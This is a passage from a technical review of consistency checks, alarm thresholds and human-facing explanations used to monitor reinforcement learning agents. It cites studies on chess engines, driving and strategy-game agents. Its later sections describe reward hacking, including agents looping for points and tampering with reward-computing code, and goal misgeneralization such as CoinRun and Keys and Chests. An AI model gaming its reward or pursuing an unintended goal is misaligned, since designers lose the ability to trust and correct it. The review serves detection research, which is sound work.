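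All these policies learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The score uses neither demonstrations nor rewards, so it would work for any agent that produces overlapping plans. But many reinforcement learning agents, including the PPO agents described earlier, choose one action at a time and have no plans to compare. We could simulate such an agent in a learned model, as Chung and colleagues did, and check whether it takes the predicted actions. If the policy always picks the same action in the same state, though, a mismatch can only mean that the model predicted the wrong state, so this would test the model. Agents that plan by searching, such as MuZero, are better candidates, as long as the monitor looks for more changes of plan than usual.

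The detection rates may not apply to reinforcement learning agents either. People demonstrate several ways of doing the same task, so an agent trained to imitate them has more options to switch between, whereas reinforcement learning usually pushes an agent towards one. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal consistently. The CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, would probably have produced much the same plan at every step.

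### Equivalent chess positions

We can compare an agent's answers to two versions of the same problem instead of comparing its outputs over time. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. People can't reliably judge its evaluation of a difficult position, but even a beginner can see when two positions are equivalent and should get the same evaluation.

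Leela's evaluations range from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Suppose Leela gives a position 0.6, then gives it −0.2 after we rotate the board in a way that doesn't matter. The true value is the same in both cases, so at least one evaluation is wrong. Since the two evaluations differ by 0.8, at least one must be off by 0.4 or more. But we can't tell whether the first, the second or both are wrong.

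Fluri and colleagues used four such checks. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Why the evaluation should stay the same | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling | Only pawns and castling depend on the board's orientation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
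| Play Leela's recommended move | The evaluation already assumes the best play | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | Each side inherits the other's prospects | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

The first row comes from 200,000 artificial positions, and the others from 400,000 positions in a database of games. For the first row, Fluri and colleagues tried seven rotations and reflections of each position and kept the largest difference. This gave them more chances to find an inconsistency in Leela, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

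Large contradictions are rare, but some are serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Here, further analysis does show which evaluation was wrong.

Failures became less common only slowly as Leela searched more. When Fluri and colleagues let it examine eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. They also used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to increase the difference between Leela's evaluations. Random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions, while three runs of the algorithm found them in 0.08% to 0.2%. The low rates in the table therefore apply to typical positions, and an opponent who looks for bad positions could find failures more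 often.

Stockfish, another very strong engine, also failed some checks of each type. Fluri and colleagues conclude that when engines differ in design, the stronger one isn't necessarily more consistent.

### Easier situations and worse outcomes

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, a 2025 paper, illustrates it with a program that calculates factorials. We may not know the factorial of 20, but the program's answer for 21 must be 21 times its answer for 20. The rule connecting the two answers is called a metamorphic relation.

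A relation can also specify how the answers should be ordered. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from 2023, to make bail decisions, then asked again with the suspects' criminal records made better or worse. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse record.

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applies ordering to reinforcement learning agents. It compares a state with a relaxed version, which is at least as easy to handle. In the paper's Highway game, for example, a car has to reach the end of a two-lane road without crashing, and removing another car from the road relaxes the state.

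Suppose a policy crashes in 10% of runs with the extra car and in 30% without it. We can show that some of the crashes are avoidable in three steps:

1. This policy crashes in 10% of runs on the busier road, so the best possible policy crashes there in at most 10%.
2. A driver on the emptier road could make exactly the same moves as on the busier one, so the best possible crash rate there is also at most 10%.
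3. The policy crashes in 30% of runs on the emptier road, so it crashes at least 20 percentage points more often than necessary.

Unlike the chess checks, this one identifies a wrong answer. The policy must be making avoidable mistakes on the emptier road, and may be making some on the busier road too.

Counting crashes alone would not show this, because some crashes are unavoidable. Eniser and colleagues used a search to check the failures in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and found that at least half were unavoidable.

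In Highway, the exact number of test states with avoidable failures can be computed. It averaged 589 per experiment, and the check found 553 of them. A faster version runs the policy once in each state with the same sequence of random events, and it found 71 of the 80 failures that were avoidable under that sequence. This version can flag a sensible decision that turned out badly by chance. In LunarLander, however, the slower test, which estimates crash rates from repeated runs, confirmed 98% of the failures that the faster version flagged.

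The slower test can flag a state by chance. It estimates each crash rate from 50 runs, compares the state with up to 500 harder versions, and flags it if any of them has a lower estimated rate. If the policy's true crash rate were 50% in the state and in all 500 harder versions, at least one version would almost certainly have a lower estimate. Eniser and colleagues consider 50 runs reasonable for their games and leave confidence limits to future work.

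Eniser and colleagues compare outcomes instead of individual actions. They also tested whether a policy that succeeds in the harder state chooses the same action in the easier one. This simpler check found only 40 of the avoidable failures in Highway, while the fast version of their outcome check found 71. The simpler check can miss failures because a policy can choose the same first action in both states and still crash later. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also compares outcomes, by checking whether a language-model agent reaches the same final state from two equivalent descriptions of a task.

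### Rules for imagined futures

Agents that plan by search make many predictions before each action, and these predictions can contain contradictions that never show up in the agent's behaviour. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) developed a tool to find these contradictions. They called it C4RL (CheckList for Reinforcement Learning), after a method for testing language software.

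The agent tested with C4RL plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II. Each player has a base at the end of two lanes and spends money on buildings that produce soldiers. Before each purchase, the agent uses a learned model to predict the results of different choices two rounds ahead. C4RL stores these predictions in a database. The user writes a rule describing something that should never happen, and C4RL lists every prediction that matches it.

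C4RL supports three types of rule:

- A static state rule checks a single imagined state. For example, a player can't have a certain type of soldier without the building that produces it.
- A transition rule checks a step from one state to the next. For example, a base can lose health but never regain it.
- A symmetry rule checks whether predictions change correctly when the situation does. For example, swapping the two lanes should swap the predicted chances of winning in them.

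The developers tried the tool on one game that their agent had lost, which contained 103,520 imagined transitions. In 26,540 of these, about a quarter, the agent wrongly imagined the enemy's top base gaining health. It made the same error about its own top base only 2,403 times. The agent also imagined soldiers called Immortals without the necessary building in 663 states, 611 of them during its final decision. It made a similar error with Banelings, a cheaper soldier that it bought more often, in only two cases. The developers suspect that the agent had too little experience with Immortals.

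These predictions are clearly errors, because the rules of the game make them impossible. Their effect on the agent's play is less clear. Despite them, the agent won 80% to 90% of its games against several other agents, and Lam and colleagues didn't test whether they caused the defeat. One way to find out would be to correct the impossible predictions, run the search again, and see whether the agent chose different purchases.

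Seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course, but didn't know the game or the agent, also wrote as many rules as they could in a two-hour session that included a 30-minute tutorial. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the game's rules and 12 described things that should usually hold. The other 16, about one in eight, were wrong and could have flagged a correct prediction as an error.

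Of the 110 usable rules, 61 were about cause and effect, 22 were about symmetry, 20 were about values outside their possible range, and 7 were about quantities that can only move in one direction. One student wrote that if the agent's top base had no health left, its chance of winning in that lane should be zero, and the agent violated even this rule. The study shows that newcomers can write useful rules quickly, but without a comparison group, it doesn't show whether they would have found fewer flaws by watching games.

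C4RL requires states that people can read. It would work for an agent that searches through actual board positions, but not for MuZero, whose imagined states are lists of numbers with no known meaning.

### Writing relations

The main drawback of these checks is the human effort they take. Eniser and colleagues needed little expertise to decide that fewer cars make driving easier, but they had to design a new relation for each of their three games. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives the relations automatically for planning problems that already have a formal description, which most video games and robot tasks lack. Its checks found faults much faster than existing search-based methods, and combining the two was almost always best.

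Templates can save some of the work. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes patterns that each cover many relations, such as requiring the second output to be a subset of the first. In the C4RL study, one student wrote a rule and then seven near-copies for other lanes and players, so Lam and colleagues suggested generating such variations automatically. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can reduce the programming by letting testers modify a simulated environment when it resets or at each step, but testers still have to decide what should happen as a result.

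Gross and colleagues warn that many relations are too weak to reveal faults. One of their examples is that a spacecraft should use more thrust when gravity increases. This doesn't specify how much more, so a policy that fired its engine slightly harder and still crashed would pass.

If a relation holds only approximately, making it stricter causes false alarms. *DeepTest* (2017) describes this problem for neural networks that steer cars. Adding rain to a camera image shouldn't change the steering angle much, but requiring exactly the same angle would flag harmless differences. The test therefore allows a squared error of up to λ times the network's mean squared error on the original images, with λ chosen by the tester. This makes the test more lenient for less accurate networks. With λ at 4, a network with a typical error of 2 degrees may be off by 4, and one with a typical error of 5 degrees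 may be off by 10.

Even relations that seem exact may depend on hidden assumptions. In Highway, removing a car is always a relaxation because the other cars keep their lanes and speeds. On a real road, the driver behind the missing car might speed up and create a new danger. Leela's evaluation can also legitimately change slightly after its recommended move is played, because the game is closer to its end and the result is less uncertain, so Fluri and colleagues don't count small differences in that check as failures. When a relation is only approximate, a violation is evidence of a mistake but doesn't prove one.

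### Mistakes that satisfy the relation

An agent passes a check if it makes the same mistake in both situations. An engine that evaluated every chess position as a draw would pass all four chess checks. A model that predicted no change from one round of Tug-of-War to the next would never show a base regaining health. More realistically, an engine might overvalue knights by the same amount before and after we rotated the board, so the rotation check would miss the error. The recommended-move check might catch it, because the evaluation could shift when the engine exchanged a knight.

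Developers can also remove the contradictions without fixing the mistakes. If a program turned all equivalent boards to the same orientation before evaluating them, rotating a board would never change the program's answer, even if that answer was wrong. Training on rotated and reflected positions has a similar but weaker effect. It may also improve the evaluations, but it makes the check less useful for telling whether they have improved.

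Whether a check exposes a wrong goal depends on what the tester counts as failure. Suppose we move the coin in a CoinRun level from the end wall to another place the agent can reach. The level is still solvable, which Eniser and colleagues show is enough for a valid comparison if the game has no random events. An agent that gets the coin at the wall but misses it in the new place has made an avoidable mistake. A tester who counted only deaths as failures would miss this mistake, because the agent survives both levels.

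## How are alarms set, and do they help people?

Most of the checks so far produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to trigger a warning. People get more warnings than they can investigate if the threshold is too low, and miss faults if it is too high. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a warning is only useful if the person reading it can work out what went wrong.

### Fixed cut-offs, standard deviations and running sums

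The simplest threshold is a fixed number. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that monitors agents during training and has a default cut-off for each check. For example, RLExplorer gives a warning if an agent repeats an action more than 10 times in an episode, or if an observation falls outside the range from −10 to 10. The researchers chose the defaults through trial and error and expert advice, and users can change them. A fixed cut-off is easy to understand, but it may not suit every task, because some agents have good reason to repeat an action, as a CoinRun agent does when it keeps running right.

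A standard-deviation rule adapts the alarm to the agent by using the average and standard deviation of its score in normal running. The alarm goes off when the score moves more than, say, three standard deviations from the average. Hafez and colleagues used this rule for bi-predictability. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a three-standard-deviation threshold gives a false alarm in about one in 370 checks (0.27%). Scores with occasional extreme values can cross the threshold much more often. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the rate is no higher than one in nine.

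An alarm can respond to single scores or to a running sum of scores. Suppose a score averages 0 in normal running, with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the average to 0.5. If the scores are normal and independent, a single-step alarm with a threshold of 3 takes about 160 steps on average to detect the fault. The fault is easier to detect in the sum of 100 scores, because it raises the sum's average to 50, while the sum's normal standard deviation is 10. But a single score of 8 would set off the single-step alarm and barely change the sum.

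A sum over a whole run, such as STAC's, also grows with the length of the run. Summing only the last 100 steps avoids this but misses very slow changes.

### Thresholds calibrated on successful runs

Another option is to base the threshold on runs known to be successful. Agia points out that monitors like STAC then need no examples of failure, which may be rare or expensive to collect.

Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee about false alarms:

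1. Choose α, the share of successful runs that may set off the alarm.
2. Record n successful runs and give each a single score, such as its highest score at any step or its final sum.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm if a new run scores above the threshold.

With 50 runs and α at 5%, the position is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. A new successful run from the same source as the other 50 is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. This holds for any distribution of scores.

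The method needs at least 19 successful runs for an α of 5%, and 99 for an α of 1%. With fewer, the position lies beyond the end of the list, so the alarm can never go off.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of runs the operator might have recorded. If many operators each calibrated a monitor on 50 runs, about 28% would get a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 5%. Recording more runs makes the rate more predictable.

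The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. (Statisticians call a slightly weaker version of this condition exchangeability.) If we calibrate a robot's monitor in one building and move the robot to another, even its successful runs may get higher scores, and the guarantee no longer applies. Unfortunately, the operator most needs a reliable monitor when the building is unfamiliar.

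Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect any failures. A monitor that scored each robot run with a random number would have the same false-alarm guarantee.

### How many alarms are real?

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step sounds low. But if an episode has 1,000 steps and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Keeping the share of episodes with a false alarm to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per step. In practice, neighbouring steps are usually similar, so false alarms tend to cluster. If they came in bursts of ten, about 10% of episodes would contain a burst, although the average would still be one false alarm per episode. The procedure above gives each run a single score before calibrating, so it doesn't require knowing how the steps are related.

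The second calculation concerns rare faults. Suppose 1% of episodes are faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of sound episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, it flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged episodes, or about 15%, are faulty.

Catching every faulty episode would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 17%, while reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. When faults are rare, a developer can therefore gain much more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few faults.

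This problem can go unnoticed in experiments because they usually contain many failures. In STAC's box-closing test, for example, more than half of the runs with unfamiliar boxes failed, so an alarm was very likely to be correct. If STAC kept its detection rate of 99% and its false-alarm rate of 6% in a workplace where 1% of runs failed, only about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

A report on a detector should therefore give:

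- the false-alarm rate per episode, measured on sound episodes that played no part in setting the threshold
- the detection rate for each type of fault, since an average can conceal a type that the detector nearly always misses
- the delay between the start of a fault and the alarm
- the share of alarms that would be real at a plausible fault rate
- the number of episodes and separately trained agents behind each figure

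### What people learned from the Frogger clips

Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether their framework helped people understand the three Frogger agents. They recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded five who did badly on a quiz about the rules or finished in under six minutes.

The framework selected short clips of each agent's behaviour, and participants watched clips of all three agents side by side. There were 11 ways of selecting the clips, and each participant saw the results of six. Most selections had four clips of about five seconds each. Participants thought they were watching human players, and the clips hid the score, the level and the remaining lives.

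After each set of clips, participants marked the areas where each player spent the most time and the areas where it needed practice. They also rated on a five-point scale whether the player could reach advanced levels, whether it needed help, and how confident they were in their answers.

The clips showed situations that were frequent or rare, situations where the agent varied its moves or nearly always made the same one, and situations with locally high or low values. One selection showed a likely route from a low-valued situation to a high-valued one. None of the selections used the contradiction checks.

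The table compares participants' average ratings of the three agents with the agents' actual results. The measure is again the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so lower numbers mean more accurate relative ratings.

| Moments shown | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
|---|---|---|
| High-valued only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Low-valued only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half high-valued, half low-valued | 0.10 | 0.04 |
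| Consistent moves only | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Varied moves only | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Half consistent, half varied | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of the six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One route from low value to high value | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people. Participants who saw only low-valued moments underestimated the optimized agent, while a mixture of high- and low-valued moments gave a much more accurate impression. Mixing frequent and rare situations also avoided the large errors that each produced alone.

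Clips of consistent moves gave a more accurate impression of the agents' relative ability than a mixture of consistent and varied moves did. But they gave a poor idea of where the high-vision agent spent its time, with a divergence of 0.70, compared with 0.14 for the mixture.

Participants did badly on both questions after watching one clip of each type, and they were also least confident then. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety of moments confused them. A monitor that runs many consistency checks and shows all their flags together could have the same effect.

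The results for the fear-water agent are hard to interpret. Sequeira and Gervasio report that participants thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was jumping onto logs. However, they measured the need for practice by the number of deaths in each area, and this agent never died in the river because it never tried to cross. Participants who correctly said that it needed practice in the river would therefore have moved the answers further from that measure.

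A separate comparison of absolute ability also gave the worst possible score, or close to it, for the fear-water agent with all 11 selections. This is probably also due to the measure. The agent lost three lives on the first level in every test game, so its results didn't vary. Even ordinary disagreement among participants would then put their ratings almost as far from the results as the measure allows.

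The study therefore provides good evidence that the choice of clips affects people's judgement, but much weaker evidence about whether people can recognise an agent that has learned the wrong task. No group watched random clips or whole games, so we can't tell how much the framework's selections helped.

### Do explanations help people find faults?

Finding a specific error in an agent's reasoning is harder than understanding its general ability. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) studied error-finding with 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken an AI class. The participants examined an agent that plays Tug-of-War, the game used to test C4RL. They could see part of the agent's search tree, including its predictions of future states and its chances of winning.

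Both groups saw the same explanations, but 33 people also followed a process based on the After-Action Review, which the US Army developed for debriefing soldiers. After each decision, they wrote down what the agent had done, why they thought it had done it, and what they would change. They answered similar questions about each problem they found in the tree. The other 32 only had to say what the agent had done and then describe any problems, in whatever order they liked.

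The explanations contained ten known bugs, such as two soldiers appearing when the agent had only enough buildings to produce one.

| | With the review process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a bug (precision) | 18% | 12% |

The process helped people find about three times as many bugs without making their reports less accurate. Khanna and colleagues say that participants using it were almost six times as likely to find a given bug, but this figure is an odds ratio, which overstates how much more likely they were. People using the process also spent more time on the task, which may explain some of the improvement.

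Even with the process, participants missed more than three-quarters of the bugs. Khanna and colleagues had found the bugs by writing scripts that searched for violations of the game's rules, and had exaggerated some because people in pilot tests rarely noticed them. This supports using consistency checks to find such errors, as long as somebody knows which rules to check. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the explanations, because everyone saw them.

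Automated warnings helped developers diagnose many more faults when Bouchoucha and colleagues tested RLExplorer with 15 people who develop reinforcement learning systems. The researchers put five faults into a short program that learns to balance a pole on a cart, and marked their locations. Participants spent 15 minutes looking for the causes by hand, then 10 minutes using the tool. They diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults by hand and another 3.13 with RLExplorer. Six people diagnosed none by hand, but everyone diagnosed at least one with the tool.

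The order of the two stages makes this comparison less convincing. Everyone worked by hand first, so they knew the program better by the time they used the tool, and no group kept working by hand for the last 10 minutes. RLExplorer also had checks for the parts of the program that contained the faults. The study shows that warnings can help with faults the tool was designed to detect, but not how people would cope with unforeseen faults or many false alarms.

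*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) tested explanations of trained agents on people who weren't machine learning experts. They watched a normal agent and a faulty one, then said which had a malfunction. They answered again after seeing how situations would have to change for the agents to choose different actions. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. The same people answered both times, so some of the increase may come from spending longer thinking about the agents. They also knew that one of the two agents was faulty, which an operator usually doesn't know.

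*ACTER* (2024) found no such benefit. It tested explanations that suggest how a different earlier action could have prevented a failure. People who saw these explanations were no better at identifying and correcting failures than people who were told only which action to change, not what to replace it with. The people who saw the full explanations reported more confidence in their understanding, so an operator's confidence isn't good evidence that an explanation works.

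People also find it difficult to infer an agent's goal, which they must do to notice that it is wrong. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people to identify agents' goals using four types of explanation. With the most successful type, 33 people identified three of the four goals and 11 identified all four. With each of the other types, at most nine people identified three or more. One type consistently led people to mistake one goal for another. These results are a reason to compare an agent's sub-goals with a written list rather than rely on people to notice a wrong goal.

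The evidence is better for specific warnings and a structured review than for simply giving people more explanations. In a 2026 paper, Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark that may provide a more direct comparison. An AI coding agent would use each explanation method to repair a faulty reinforcement learning agent, and the score would be the repaired agent's performance. Some attempts would use no explanation method, to show how much each method adds. The paper has no results yet.

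### Finding the cause of a flag

A flag shows where two records disagree, but the same disagreement can have several causes. The following tests can help distinguish them.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Recalculate the logged quantities with separate code | The program's numbers are different |
| Change in the environment | Run the same agent in the original environment | The flag disappears |
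| Too little training | Continue the original training | The flag becomes rarer and performance improves |
| Wrong reward | Compare the returns from the intended behaviour and the agent's behaviour | The intended behaviour earns less |
| Wrong goal | Make the same comparison in a situation where the agent goes wrong | The intended behaviour earns more, but the agent competently does something else |

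The three-square maze with the misplaced reward is an example of a wrong reward, and CoinRun is an example of a wrong goal. More training on the original CoinRun levels wouldn't reliably correct the goal, because the coin is always at the end wall in those levels.

Causes can also occur together. The fear-water agent had both a distorted reward and too little experience of crossing the river, so correcting the penalty alone might not have been enough.

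Environment changes include faulty sensors. Rachum and colleagues plan to use faults such as a cooling system trained in summer and run in winter, and a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. Either could cause unexpected prediction errors, but an engineer could identify the sensor fault with another thermometer.

Another of their test environments is a grid with small treasures worth 1 point and large ones worth 10. An agent that settles for small treasures might have a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. Its training program might have capped every reward at 1, or somebody might have set the large treasure's reward to 1.5. The agent's values can help distinguish these faults. If we assume that taking a large treasure ends the episode, an agent that has learned accurate values would assign these to the squares on the way to it:

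| Fault | Value one step away | Value two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.9 |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Rewards capped at 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Large treasure worth 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.49 |

In all four cases, the TD error is zero if we calculate it with the settings the agent trained on, so an internal check can't detect the problem. We can detect it by using the intended settings instead. For the agent trained with the faulty discount factor, for example, moving from the second square to the first then gives an error of 0 + 0.99 × 10 − 3 = 6.9. The designer's settings are an external expectation, like a list of goals.

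RLExplorer automates part of the search for software bugs. One check recalculates the targets that a Q-learning program uses to update its values and compares them with the program's own figures. Another compares the agent's neural network with its target network, a second copy that many programs update only occasionally to keep learning stable. The two should match just after the copy is updated and differ at other times, so a departure from this pattern points to a specific part of the code.

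Bouchoucha and colleagues tested the tool on 11 faulty programs that people posted on Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. The tool correctly diagnosed 10 of the 12 faults in these programs, but missed an incorrect calculation of discounted rewards and the absence of a neural network component. It increased running time by 16% on average. Nine of the 11 programs were for balancing a pole on a cart, so the results may not apply to larger systems.

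The tool also produced warnings about faults that the posts didn't mention. Bouchoucha and colleagues examined these and judged them relevant to the main fault, but didn't measure a false-alarm rate. In one program that lacked exploration, RLExplorer also reported abnormal variation in the agent's choices and high uncertainty. These are plausible effects of the same fault, but a developer who treated them as separate faults could waste time looking for two that didn't exist.

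Bouchoucha and colleagues acknowledge that a symptom can have several causes, so the tool's suggested cause may be wrong. A developer can test it by correcting the suspected fault, retraining the agent, and checking whether the warning disappears. Because training is partly random, the test requires several runs with and without the correction.

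## Which failures leave an agent fully consistent?

Consistency checks miss some faulty agents. An agent that has learned the wrong task perfectly can still predict its rewards accurately, choose the actions it values most, and make the same plan every time.

### One set of records, two designers

Suppose two designers each build the three-square maze and attach the reward to the bottom door. One wants the agent to leave by that door, but the other meant to reward the top door. If both run the same training program with the same random numbers, they get identical agents with identical logs.

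An internal check is a calculation on those logs, so its result must be the same for both designers. If it flags the agents, the first designer gets a false alarm, and if it doesn't, the check misses the second designer's mistake.

The same argument applies to any reward function. If an agent is optimal for its reward and predicts its returns exactly, its TD errors average zero, its actions are the best ones according to its values, and its sub-goals reflect the reward it trained on. This holds whether or not anybody wanted that reward. The contradictory-values check might still flag the agent for waiting for a delayed reward, but it would do so for both designers.

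The argument's premises are that the check uses only the agent's records and that those records contain no information about what the designer wanted. A person watching a racing boat circle the same few checkpoints to score points can tell that something is wrong only because they know what a race is for.

Two badly trained agents could also have identical logs, so the argument doesn't require the agent to be optimal. Optimality still matters because an optimal agent with exact values has no other faults for the checks to find. A real agent usually has some, and investigating them may lead a developer to discover the wrong reward by accident.

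For example, an agent might earn 1 point per step with γ = 0.9, so its value estimate settles at 10. It then discovers a loop that pays 3 points per step. Its first TD error in the loop is 3 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 2. Once it has learned that the loop is worth 30, the error is 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0. The training log contains a burst of positive errors that a log of the finished agent would lack. An agent that discovered a better way of doing the intended task would produce the same burst, so the developer can use the errors only to decide when to look at the behaviour.

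### When the reward is wrong

The loop is a case of reward hacking if the designer never wanted the agent to circle. Detecting it reliably requires information about the intended outcome besides the reward. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes one way to supply this information, which is to change something that shouldn't affect the quality of a behaviour and check whether the score changes. For instance, if a simulated runner scores highly only because of a quirk in the physics program, a slight change to the program should reduce its score far more than an ordinary runner's. The test applies a metamorphic relation to the reward, and a person still has to decide which changes shouldn't matter.

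The paper's first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes the reinforcement learning experiments, which used 15 environments, including video games, simulated robots and three tasks built to provoke reward hacking. Five experts agreed on a "true objective" for each environment, to compare with the reward. For example, a recommendation system might be rewarded for clicks when its true objective is to satisfy users.

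Six detectors then looked for different signs of hacking:

- an unusual ratio of reward to true objective
- a drop in the correlation between reward and true objective over 50 steps
- unusual patterns in the rewards
- sequences of actions unlike those in normal episodes
- scores far outside the usual range
- unauthorised changes to the program that computes the reward

Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. The combined detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged involved hacking.

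The effects of removing individual detectors fit the two-designers argument. Shihab and colleagues measured overall accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Removing either of the detectors that use the true objective reduced the score from 0.80 to 0.76, while removing any one of the other four left it at about 0.79 or 0.80. The best general-purpose anomaly detector, which had no access to the true objective, still scored a fairly high 0.70, probably because hacking often looks different from normal behaviour. But this detector also relied on human judgement, because it learned what was normal from episodes that experts had labelled.

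The revised paper gives the same detection rate and share of correct alarms for its stress test as the first version gave for the six detectors, but the first version contains no stress test. I therefore wouldn't treat these two figures as evidence for the stress test. The first version also contradicts the 21.3% figure, because it describes all 2,156 labelled episodes as free of hacking when it explains how the anomaly detector was trained.

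Even if the figures are right, they come from an experiment in which hacking was common. They imply that the detectors flagged about 6% of the sound episodes. At the same error rates, only about 12% of the alarms would be correct if 1% of episodes involved hacking.

The detectors also need somebody to measure the true objective. A developer who could afford to measure it in every episode could train the agent on it directly. The method is more useful when measurement is expensive, as with a survey of users, and the developer can pay for it in only a sample of episodes.

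### When the reward is right but the goal is wrong

Goal misgeneralization is easier to detect than reward misspecification because the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly on it, while an agent that misgeneralizes scores poorly in the new situation. A developer who can still compute the reward there can therefore detect the failure, but a low score could also result from incompetence.

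To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ that the agent has taken. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal. The other is that it was following a fixed rule without aiming at anything, which makes it what they call a device. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible rules d

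Here η is the probability assigned to each goal or rule before seeing the path. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent is higher than p_device on average for its paths. Such a policy is pursuing a goal other than the reward.

The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Any square the agent could reach was a possible goal, and a device chose its move based on what was directly in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

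| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly separates wandering from purposeful movement, but it gives the same probability to paths that lead to the right place and the wrong place, which only the reward distinguishes. The researchers built these paths from simple rules, such as "take the shortest route", so the experiment tests the definition on clear cases rather than on trained agents.

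The calculation can also estimate which goal best explains a path. A developer could compare that goal with the intended one. This resembles the sub-goal check but doesn't need the agent's values. However, Langosco and colleagues say that for large environments the sums quickly become intractable and sensible prior probabilities for the goals are hard to choose.

A wrong goal can also be something the agent needs. In Keys and Chests, another game from the same paper, the agent moves through a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent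 the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

A list of intended goals could easily miss this fault. A careful designer might well include "pick up a key", because the agent can't open a chest without one. To catch the fault, the designer would have to specify that a key counts only while unopened chests remain.

### How rare can the revealing cases be?

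Ordinary training can allow an agent to pursue a wrong goal even if the agent sometimes meets situations where the right goal calls for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a true goal and a proxy goal, such as "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner where the cheese usually is".

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than a fixed amount C under the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels is distinguishing, and that share rises to β after deployment. Training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

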